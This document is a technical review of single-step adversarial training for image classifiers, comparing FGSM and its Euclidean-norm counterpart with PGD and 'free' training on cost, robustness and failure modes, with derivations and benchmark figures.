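# Single-step adversarial training under the infinity norm and the Euclidean norm: cost, robustness and failure

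## Adversarial training, norms and the cost of the inner search

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. For each training image, an algorithm searches for a slight change that makes the network's error as large as possible, and the network then learns from the changed image under its correct label. The search must be repeated in every round of training because the network keeps changing, and training commonly takes several times as much computation as a result. Single-step methods reduce the search to one step. Researchers first developed them for changes measured in the infinity norm, which limits how far any single pixel value may move. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the approach to the Euclidean norm, which limits the overall length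 of the change.

The inputs that such a search produces are called adversarial examples, and the best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved the photograph's colour values up or down by 0.007 on the input scale of the image classifier GoogLeNet. This is about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, and a person can't see it. The radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the picture with a caption stating that GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%.

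Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. Each value moves by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with n, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. They argued that networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

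Random noise does much less harm than adversarial perturbations because its effects on the network's output mostly cancel, and for the same reason it makes poor training material. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. The error was 86.2% or 90.4% after training on random noise, depending on the kind of noise, and 17.9% after training on adversarial examples. The benefit comes from searching for harmful directions, so adversarial training has to include that search, which takes extra computation.

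### Two nested problems

Some notation first. Let x be an input with d coordinates, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The perturbation δ is the change that an attacker adds to x. The radius ε is the largest perturbation allowed, in a stated norm. The L-infinity norm of δ is the size of its largest coordinate; the Euclidean or L2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single min-max problem:

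min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss the most while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. The formula is attractive because a low enough inner maximum guarantees robustness to every allowed perturbation, including those that no known attack would find.

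Nobody can compute the inner maximum for a network of useful size. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*. Training therefore uses the perturbation that a practical search finds, where the loss is at most the true maximum. A weak search can make the network look safer than it is, and this is a standing concern with any shortcut.

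The outer update holds the perturbation δ fixed and, as in ordinary training, takes a gradient descent step on the weights using the loss at x + δ. This step needs justification because the worst δ changes with the weights. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst δ gives a descent direction for the whole problem if the loss is continuously differentiable and the maximiser is exact. Neither condition holds here, because common network units have kinks and the search is only approximate. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell consistently during training.

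### Projected gradient descent

For the inner search they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) In practice it handles a whole batch of images in parallel. For one image it runs like this:

1. Set δ to zero, or to a random point of the allowed set. The second option is a random start, and Mądry and colleagues used it.
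2. Run the network forward on x + δ to get the loss, then backward to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Take a step of size α uphill. Under the L-infinity norm, add α·sign(g), which moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by α. Under the Euclidean norm, add α·g/‖g‖₂, which moves δ a distance α along the gradient.
4. Project δ back into the allowed set. Under the L-infinity norm, clip each coordinate to the interval from −ε to ε. Under the Euclidean norm, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε, and otherwise leave it alone.
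5. Trim any coordinate that pushes a pixel outside its valid range, and go back to step 2 until K steps are done.

Both projections pick the nearest allowed point, but only rescaling always preserves the perturbation's direction. For example, with a radius of 0.03, clipping turns the perturbation (0.05, −0.01) into (0.03, −0.01), shrinking only the large coordinate. Rescaling gives roughly (0.029, −0.006), shrinking both coordinates by the same factor.

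On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, that radius is 8/255. Seven such steps could move a coordinate by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the radius of 8.

Mądry and colleagues examined how close PGD gets to the true maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five examples. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find perturbations with much higher loss, though they acknowledged that an isolated higher maximum could exist. This is decent evidence that PGD approximates the worst case, but it concerns PGD run for many steps.

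Researchers usually test a trained network by running PGD with more steps than in training and several random starts. They report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a specified attack and radius. The other standard test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning and includes one attack that doesn't use gradients. Both tests give only an upper bound on true robustness.

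Adversarial training makes a network much more robust but lowers its accuracy on clean images. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which an ordinary network classified 95.01% of clean test images correctly, but none under 20-step PGD at 8/255. A network trained with seven-step PGD classified 87.25% of clean images correctly and 45.84% under the same attack.

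### Counting the passes

The natural unit of compute is the forward-backward pass, which runs a batch through the network and then back to compute gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch, for the weight update. Training with K-step PGD needs K + 1 passes, K to search for the perturbation and one to update the weights. The search passes must run one after another because each starts from the perturbation the last one produced.

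Adversarial training takes 8 backward passes per weight update with seven steps and 2 with one step. Going from seven steps to one therefore reduces the number of passes by a factor of four rather than seven, because the weight update still needs its own pass. Single-step training still takes twice as many passes as ordinary training. The same counting applies outside image classification. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which studies networks that predict the consequences of actions, reports twice the backward passes of ordinary training for one step, three times for two steps and four times for three. Its experiments used one step because two or three did not consistently do better.

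*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports the time per epoch (one sweep through the training data) on CIFAR-10 for three methods. Seven-step PGD took 104.94 seconds and one-step training took 25.36 seconds. The "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues, which computes the weight gradient and the input gradient in a single pass, took 13.08 seconds. The ratio of these times is 8.0 to 1.9 to 1, which matches the count of passes almost exactly.

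Other measurements are lower than fourfold, partly because passes differ in how much computation they need. A weight update involves three computations of similar size: the forward run, the gradients that travel back through the layers, and the gradients for the weights themselves. An attack pass can skip the third. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) therefore estimates that an attack pass takes about 4ND operations for a language model with N parameters and D tokens of text, while the usual estimate for a full training pass is 6ND. By these estimates, seven-step training takes 34ND operations and one-step training takes 10ND, a ratio of 3.4.

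Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, found a wider gap on MNIST. An epoch with K attack passes took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds, so each pass added about half the time of an ordinary training epoch. By this formula, an epoch takes about 24 seconds with K = 7 and 8 seconds with K = 1. Goodwin and colleagues measured roughly the same threefold saving under the Euclidean norm.

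Wong and colleagues needed 10 epochs of seven-step training to reach 45% robust accuracy, but 15 epochs of one-step training. These took 17.49 and 6.34 minutes, so one-step training was about four times faster per epoch but only 2.8 times faster at reaching the same accuracy. The second figure is the fairer comparison when the goal is a robust network.

The largest distortions come from changes unrelated to the search. Wong and colleagues also ran the original seven-step code of Mądry and colleagues on their own hardware, and it took nearly 83 hours. Most of the reduction from 83 hours to 6 minutes comes from a smaller network, far fewer epochs under a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. These changes help seven-step training just as well, and they cut its time to 17 minutes. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) avoids this confusion by using the same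 network, schedule and data for every method. On CIFAR-10, its multi-step PGD training took 6,954 seconds and plain single-step training took 1,996, a ratio of 3.5. It is reasonable to expect multi-step training to take three to four times as long as single-step training.

### Two balls of different shape

The number ε means different things under the two norms, and comparisons that ignore this go wrong. A ball is the set of perturbations within a given radius, whatever its shape. The L-infinity ball is a cube, so each coordinate can move by up to ε regardless of the others. The Euclidean ball is round, so moving one coordinate reduces how far the others can move.

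We can compare perturbations bounded by different norms by their Euclidean length, or L2 norm. The longest perturbations in the cube reach its corners, where all d coordinates have moved by ε, so their length is √(d·ε²) = ε√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. The standard radii for this dataset in RobustBench are 8/255 (about 0.0314) under the L-infinity norm and 0.5 under the Euclidean norm. A perturbation at a corner of the L-infinity cube has a Euclidean length of 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the Euclidean limit. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5, spread evenly over all the values, changes each by 0.5 / 55.4 ≈ 0.0090, or 2.3/255. If one network has higher robust accuracy at the Euclidean radius of 0.5 than another has at the L-infinity radius of 8/255, that is therefore little evidence that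 the first network is more robust.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. Goodwin and colleagues used a Euclidean radius of 3 at this size, which, spread evenly over the image, allows a change of 3/388 ≈ 0.0077, or about 2/255, per coordinate. Shafahi and colleagues give the same rough equivalence. This is slightly less change per coordinate than a radius of 0.5 allows on a 32 by 32 colour image. On MNIST, where √d is exactly 28, the customary L-infinity radius of 0.3 allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8.4. Johnson and Rim put the length of the images at about 9.2, so the perturbation can be almost as long as the image.

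An infinity-norm ball, which is a cube, and a Euclidean ball are not equivalent even when their longest perturbations have the same length. Only the corners of the cube reach ε√d. A point drawn at random from the CIFAR-10 cube at 8/255 has a length of about 1.0, and the valid pixel range limits perturbations further because a black pixel cannot get darker. The Euclidean ball also includes points outside the cube. At a radius of 0.5, it allows a single colour value to change by half its full range, about sixteen times what the cube allows at 8/255, so neither of these two standard CIFAR-10 balls contains the other.

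### Why train under the Euclidean norm

The Euclidean norm is of interest partly because of the features a network learns when trained against it. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued that a network trained to ignore small changes that people also ignore will tend to rely on features that people use. They trained networks against Euclidean perturbations and examined the features in the second-to-last layer. In one experiment, they adjusted a starting image until its features matched those of a target image. The result came to resemble the target when they used the robust network, but still looked much like the starting image when they used an ordinary one, even though the features matched. In another, they adjusted an image to increase a single feature. This produced patterns that a person could name with the robust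 network, but mostly meaningless texture with the ordinary one. Goodwin and colleagues wanted to get this property with less computation, for settings where operators need explanations as well as security.

The effect is real but not specific to the Euclidean norm. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that large perturbations of robust networks often look like members of another class, with examples from networks trained under each norm. Tests with people support the basic claim. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people choosing among twelve categories recognised images generated from a Euclidean-robust network significantly better than those from an ordinary one. But a network with recognisable features may still not judge images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared people's labels with those of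 robust classifiers on images generated to make the classifiers disagree, and concluded that robustness does not guarantee human-like categorisation.

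## How one gradient step replaces many

PGD recomputes the gradient after every step because the gradient changes as the perturbation grows. If the gradient were the same everywhere in the allowed set, computing it once would be enough to find the worst perturbation. Single-step methods compute the gradient only once, as if it were constant.

### The best step on a linear loss

Let g now be the input gradient at the clean image x. For a small perturbation,

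L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ over all coordinates. Only the second term depends on δ, so the inner maximization reduces to making g·δ as large as possible within the radius. That problem has an exact solution.

Under the L-infinity norm the coordinates move independently, so each should go the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry:

δ = ε·sign(g)

This step raises the linear estimate of the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the step in 2014 and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

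Under the Euclidean norm, the coordinates share one budget. The product g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the best perturbation points straight along the gradient and uses the whole radius:

δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) describes the fast gradient method (FGM) as a single gradient step of the largest allowed norm. This step raises the loss by an estimated ε‖g‖₂.

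Both steps are cases of one formula. The Lp norm of δ is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ, and Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the linear problem for any p:

δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

The estimated rise is now ε‖g‖_q, where the Lq norm is the "dual" of the Lp norm. The dual of L-infinity is L1, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. The exponent 1/(p−1) controls how strongly the step depends on the sizes of the gradient entries. At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the step is proportional to the gradient. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0, until only the signs of the entries matter. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the whole budget goes to the largest entry. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) derives the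 same result and notes that the best step may not be unique at the two extremes. Under the L-infinity norm, for example, a coordinate with zero gradient can take any allowed value without affecting the estimate.

The linear step finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, but only approximately for deep networks. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and for a given label its loss either only rises or only falls as that sum grows, so the perturbation that moves the sum furthest in the harmful direction also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images after an FGSM step with a radius of 0.25.

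### A gradient with one large entry

Suppose an input has four coordinates and the gradient is g = (9, 3, −3, 1), which has an L1 norm of 16 and a Euclidean norm of 10. An L-infinity radius of 0.1 gives a step of Euclidean length 0.1 × √4 = 0.2, so a fair comparison uses a Euclidean radius of 0.2.

| Norm and radius | Step | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 |
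| Euclidean, 0.2 | (0.18, 0.06, −0.06, 0.02) | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |
| L1, 0.2 | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 |

The Euclidean step raises the linear estimate of the loss more than any other perturbation of the same Euclidean length. The first coordinate accounts for 81% of that rise, compared with 56% of the rise from FGSM. FGSM moves the last coordinate, where the gradient is 1, as far as the first, where it is 9. The L-infinity norm limits each coordinate separately, so moving the last coordinate does not reduce how far the first can move.

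FGSM is also more sensitive than FGM to sign changes in small gradient entries. If the last entry changes from 1 to −1, the last coordinate of the FGSM step changes from 0.1 to −0.1, a difference of 0.2, which equals the length of the entire perturbation. The same coordinate of the FGM step changes only from 0.02 to −0.02. When many entries are close to zero, two nearly identical gradients can therefore produce quite different FGSM perturbations but only slightly different FGM ones.

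### Single-step training as a gradient penalty

Substituting the best step into the linear estimate shows what a network trained this way is minimising. To first order, it is

L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ with FGSM, and L(x) + ε‖g‖₂ with FGM.

Single-step training thus acts like ordinary training with an added penalty on the size of the input gradient, and the attack's norm determines how that size is measured. In the example above, the penalties are 1.6 and 2.0.

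Adding the penalty directly to the loss would also work, but it requires double backpropagation, which differentiates the input gradient g with respect to the weights and takes more computation. Single-step training avoids this by holding δ fixed and taking an ordinary weight gradient at x + δ. To first order, this gradient equals the weight gradient at x plus the derivative of g·δ with respect to the weights. For the best δ, that derivative is exactly the derivative of the penalty.

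Early researchers disagreed about which norm made the better penalty. Lyu and colleagues favoured the Euclidean norm because it treats all directions of the gradient alike. They trained networks with the Euclidean step five years before Goodwin and colleagues did, though mainly to improve accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried adding the scaled gradient instead of its sign and found a much weaker benefit. They thought this might be because the resulting examples were easier to classify.

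Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10 in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They trained some small convolutional networks with explicit L1 or L2 gradient penalties and others with the corresponding L-infinity or Euclidean attacks, over a range of strengths. Each penalty and its matching attack produced almost the same accuracy, gradient size and vulnerability. Seven-step PGD training gave similar curves. Once they rescaled the radii by √d, as in the comparison of ball sizes, the results for the two norms also nearly coincided.

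This supports the linear account well, but only for small perturbations. The attack in the evaluation moved each value by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, roughly a sixth of the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

### Curvature and the size of the error

The next term in the expansion of the loss is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. This term measures how the gradient changes along δ. If the curvature is at most λ in every direction throughout the allowed set, the linear estimate is wrong by at most ½λ‖δ‖₂². The bound depends on the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation, even when the perturbation is limited in the L-infinity norm.

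On CIFAR-10, an FGSM step of 8/255 has a squared length of about 3.02, while a Euclidean step of 0.5 has a squared length of 0.25. If the curvature is the same, the bound is therefore about twelve times as large for the L-infinity step. But the curvature may differ, because it depends on how the network was trained.

Most image networks have kinks where second derivatives do not exist, so the argument must be tested directly. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) took perturbations at the corners of the L-infinity cube with a radius of 8/255 and set more and more of their coordinates to zero, which reduces a perturbation's Euclidean length but keeps its largest coordinate at 8/255. Averaged over 512 CIFAR-10 test images, the error of the linear estimate depended strongly on Euclidean length. The error was larger for FGSM perturbations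 than for random corners, and far smaller on a PGD-trained network than on an ordinary one.

That last result helps explain why such a crude search can work, because successful adversarial training makes the loss more nearly linear, which makes the single step more accurate. The linear approximation can still fail, however. Mądry and colleagues found some adversarial perturbations for which g·δ was negative, so the estimated change in loss was negative even though the loss actually rose. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020) traces the weakness of FGSM-trained networks to large curvature along the FGSM direction, which makes the FGSM and PGD perturbations point in different directions. In its tests with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, a PGD-trained network scored 0.178 and an FGSM-trained one 0.022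 on a Euclidean measure of robustness, where higher is better.

### Early success and a failed test

Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM as soon as they had derived it, weighting the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version equally. Part of the attraction was better accuracy on clean images. The error of their MNIST network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network with a different stopping rule averaged 0.78%. They measured their adversarial error of 17.9% with FGSM itself, so it does not show how the network would fare against a search with more steps.

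Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested single-step adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With radii from 2/255 to 16/255, the trained network classified about 74% of one-step adversarial images correctly, close to its 77.6% on clean images. An ordinary network classified about 30% of the adversarial images correctly.

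Adversarial training helped very little against the iterative version of the same attack. The trained network's accuracy was 29.1% at 2/255, 7.5% at 4/255 and 1.5% at 16/255, compared with 23.3%, 5.5% and 0.7% for the ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but saw no benefit and suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on plain FGSM could classify FGSM images better than clean ones, an effect they named label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and the resulting pattern is so regular that a network can learn to predict the label from it. The effect disappeared when they built the examples without the correct label or with several steps. High accuracy under the training attack may therefore reflect a learned shortcut.

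After Mądry and colleagues showed in 2017 that PGD training resisted iterative attacks, single-step training seemed not worth pursuing. The next attempt to reduce the computation kept the repeated steps but spread them over successive weight updates.

### "Free" adversarial training

PGD training takes only the input gradient from its search passes and only the weight gradient from its final pass. The free training of Shafahi and colleagues uses both gradients from every pass, as follows:

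1. Set δ to zero at the beginning of training.
2. Take a batch of images and run the network forward and backward once on x + δ, obtaining both gradients.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
4. Add ε·sign(g) to δ and clip each coordinate to the interval from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has had m passes. Then move to the next batch without resetting δ.

The repetition in step 5 is necessary because a single pass updates the perturbation only once. To keep the total computation constant, Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs by m. The search is looser than PGD because the weights change between updates of δ, and every new batch starts with a perturbation computed for different images.

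Free adversarial training nevertheless worked on CIFAR-10. With m = 8, it took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The free network classified 46.33% of test images correctly under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 45.53% for the PGD-trained network. On clean images, its accuracy was 85.96%, about a percentage point lower than the PGD-trained network's. With m = 2, the free network classified 91.45% of clean images correctly, but only 33.92% under 20-step PGD with no restarts.

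The results on ImageNet were more mixed. At 2/255 and m = 4, a network trained in about two days on four graphics processors reached 43.4% robust accuracy and 64.4% accuracy on clean images. At 4/255, free training reached 31.8% under 100-step PGD, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% but took 3.46 times as long. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used free training for its robust networks.

### A random start and a longer step

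Free training takes full FGSM steps, yet its networks resisted PGD and FGSM-trained ones did not. Wong and colleagues suspected that the important difference was the starting point. A perturbation left over from the previous batch has little to do with the current images, so perhaps any start away from zero would do. They replaced it with random noise:

δ = clip(η + α·sign(g), −ε, ε)

Here each coordinate of η is drawn uniformly from −ε to ε, and g is the gradient at the noisy point x + η. If a coordinate's noise has the opposite sign to its gradient, a step of size α = ε is too short to reach the far face of the cube. Wong and colleagues used α = 1.25ε, or 10/255 at a radius of 8/255.

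Their CIFAR-10 results below come from attacks with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. All the networks used the same architecture and style of accelerated learning-rate schedule. Training lasted 30 epochs for the FGSM variants, 40 for PGD and 96 for free training.

| Training method | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
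| FGSM, previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 8/255 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Moving the start away from zero raised robustness from none to 44%. A step of 16/255 removed this benefit. That step is twice the radius, so it moves every coordinate to a face of the cube, wherever the coordinate started.

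Wong and colleagues concluded that the method was as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published. But the PGD network that Wong and colleagues trained with the faster schedule was 4.6 points better than their best FGSM network, though it took more than five times as long to train. Their six-minute run to 45% robust accuracy used the same FGSM recipe with fewer epochs. Free training needed 80 epochs to reach that level and took about as long as seven-step PGD.

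On ImageNet at 2/255, random-start FGSM reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12.1 hours. Free training reached 43.3% in 52.2 hours, with higher clean accuracy (64.4% against 60.9%). FGSM was faster partly because it used lower-precision arithmetic, which would have cut free training to 38.8 hours, and smaller images early in training. When Wong and colleagues gave free training the same accelerations and compute at 4/255, it reached at most 27.8% robust accuracy, against 30.2% for FGSM. They cautioned that they had not tuned the accelerations for free training.

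FGSM results had misled researchers before, so two small MNIST networks were also checked with a method that determines exactly whether any allowed perturbation changes the label. At a radius of 0.1, 96.8% of images were proven robust after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. No stronger attack can lower these figures, but the check is too slow for networks of practical size.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had already used a random start with FGSM, but it placed the start at a corner of a cube half the size and then took a step of ε/2. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues found that this version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Drawing the start from anywhere in the whole cube raised the average to 72.9%, and also taking a full step of ε raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point. Taking the full step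 without changing the start did not help.

Their explanation was that random noise makes the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes each coordinate by exactly −ε or ε, except for the rare coordinate with zero gradient, and the 2017 version yields only −ε, 0 or ε. A network could learn to resist those values and remain vulnerable to the values between them. Random noise spread over the cube fills in these intermediate values.

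These scores are from 2020. The recipe is now mainly a baseline. *SORA* (2026), for example, uses it with the same 10/255 step. Pan and Yao list newer methods that start from gradient information accumulated earlier in training. The uniform noise and the sign step are specific to the L-infinity cube, so Goodwin and colleagues had to adapt both for the Euclidean ball.

### Does the noise matter, or only the length?

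Within months, Andriushchenko and Flammarion disputed the explanation that training needs varied perturbations. They trained networks with ten-step PGD but moved every coordinate of the final perturbation to −ε or ε, so that training used only corners of the cube. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training. Plain FGSM, which also uses corners, ended at 0.00%. Robustness depended on finding a corner where the loss was high.

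They proposed that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. Plain FGSM always has a Euclidean length of ε√d. Their lemma gives a limit for the average length with a random start, for step sizes from 0 to 2ε:

average of ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

The right-hand side is the root-mean-square length, which an average length can never exceed, and in high dimensions the two are almost equal. The value at α = 1.25ε is easy to work out by hand. Take a coordinate with a positive gradient. It starts anywhere from −ε to ε with equal probability, so after the step it lies between 0.25ε and 2.25ε. In five cases out of eight it has passed ε, and clipping brings it back to ε. Otherwise it is spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε. The clipped cases contribute 0.625ε² to the mean square and the others 0.164ε², for a total of 0.789ε². The square root is 0.888ε, so the perturbation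 has about 0.89 of the full FGSM length. (The calculation treats the noise in a coordinate as independent of the gradient's sign there. This is not strictly true, since the gradient comes from the noisy image, but one coordinate among thousands should have little influence.)

At a radius of 8/255, 0.89 of the full length corresponds to plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255. The squared length, which controls the error bound, is 21% smaller. This suggests removing the noise and shortening the step to 7/255 as a test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks of each kind on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at 8/255 with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts.

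| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| Plain FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| Random-start FGSM, step 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

The difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between runs, so randomness is not necessary for this level of robustness. It may not have been necessary for the ImageNet result either, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM trained without collapse at 2/255 and 4/255 on the same schedule.

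All three methods in the test, however, used early stopping, which ends training before robustness collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that without early stopping, plain FGSM worked up to a radius of 6/255 and random-start FGSM up to 9/255. The random-start perturbation at 9/255 is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 8/255, yet plain FGSM collapsed at 8/255, so the noise seems to make training more stable than the shorter length alone would.

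The gradient is computed at the noisy point x + η, so the accuracy of the linear estimate depends on the distance moved from there rather than from x. With α = 1.25ε, the root-mean-square length of this movement is about 0.95ε√d, a much smaller reduction from ε√d than the lemma's 0.89ε√d. *Make Some Noise* (2022) points out that clipping shortens the gradient step and leaves the perturbation more like random noise. Here, clipping reduces the average movement of a coordinate from 1.25ε to 0.86ε. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) instead treats the noise as part of the image and starts the adversarial perturbation from zero at the noisy image. The total change from the original image can then exceed ε, so if noise still helps, keeping the perturbation short cannot be the only reason.

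## The Euclidean version and what it achieved

Goodwin and colleagues kept the outline of random-start FGSM and replaced the three parts that depend on the L-infinity norm: the noise, the sign step and the clipping to the cube. With pixel values between 0 and 1, their algorithm treats each training image x as follows:

1. Draw a random start η uniformly from the Euclidean ball of radius ε.
2. Run the network forward and backward on x + η to obtain the input gradient g.
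3. Take a step of length 1.5ε along the gradient, which gives η + 1.5ε·g/‖g‖₂.
4. If the result is longer than ε, rescale it to length ε.
5. Clip any coordinate that would push a pixel below 0 or above 1. The outcome is δ.
6. Update the weights with the loss at x + δ, averaged over the batch.

The clipping in step 5 only moves coordinates towards zero, so δ stays inside the ball. The factor of 1.5 follows Wong and colleagues' advice to step somewhat further than the radius, though a long step has a different effect in the Euclidean version.

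### What the random start does to the perturbation

In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the random start has a length of almost exactly ε and is almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient. A two-dimensional drawing of the algorithm is misleading because a random point in a disc lies on average two thirds of the way from the centre to the edge, and its direction may well be along the gradient or against it.

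In d dimensions, a ball of radius 0.99ε has 0.99^d times the volume of a ball of radius ε. For d = 3,072, this factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so almost every random start drawn uniformly from the larger ball has a length between 0.99ε and ε.

For the direction, take d perpendicular axes, one of them along the gradient. The squared cosines between η and these axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The cosine between the start and the gradient is therefore typically about 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. (The gradient comes from the noisy image and so depends a little on η, but this should matter only if the loss curves strongly in most directions.)

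The start and the gradient step thus form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, with lengths ε and 1.5ε. Their sum has a length of √(1 + 2.25)·ε ≈ 1.80ε. Rescaling it to ε leaves

δ ≈ 0.83ε along the gradient + 0.55ε along the noise.

The perturbation keeps its full length ε, and its cosine to the gradient is 0.83, so it raises the linear estimate of the loss by 83% as much as plain FGM would with the same gradient. Changing the step length α changes the perturbation's direction but not its length. The cosine is α/√(ε² + α²), which is 0.71 for α = ε and 0.89 for α = 2ε.

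The random start works differently in the L-infinity cube. The table compares each recipe with the plain one-step attack in the same norm, again assuming the noise is independent of the gradient.

| Relative to the plain one-step attack | L-infinity, step 1.25ε | Euclidean, step 1.5ε |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of δ | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Cosine between δ and the plain step | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Estimated rise in loss | 0.86 | 0.83 |
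| Distance from the noisy point to the final point | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The noise mainly shortens the perturbation under the L-infinity norm, but turns it away from the gradient under the Euclidean norm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the benefit of the L-infinity start to the shorter perturbation, an explanation that cannot apply to a perturbation that keeps its length. It may still apply slightly in the Euclidean case, since in the last row of the table the distance over which the linear estimate has to hold is about 6% less than ε.

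A long step is also less risky in the Euclidean ball. Under the L-infinity norm, a step of 2ε erases the random start and its benefit, but no finite step does this in the Euclidean ball. As the step grows, δ approaches the plain FGM step, which has the same length. It is less clear whether the random start helps at all. On a linear loss it only weakens the attack, so any benefit must come from the loss's curvature or from the variety of the perturbations. Goodwin and colleagues did not report results for training with plain FGM, which would have been the obvious control.

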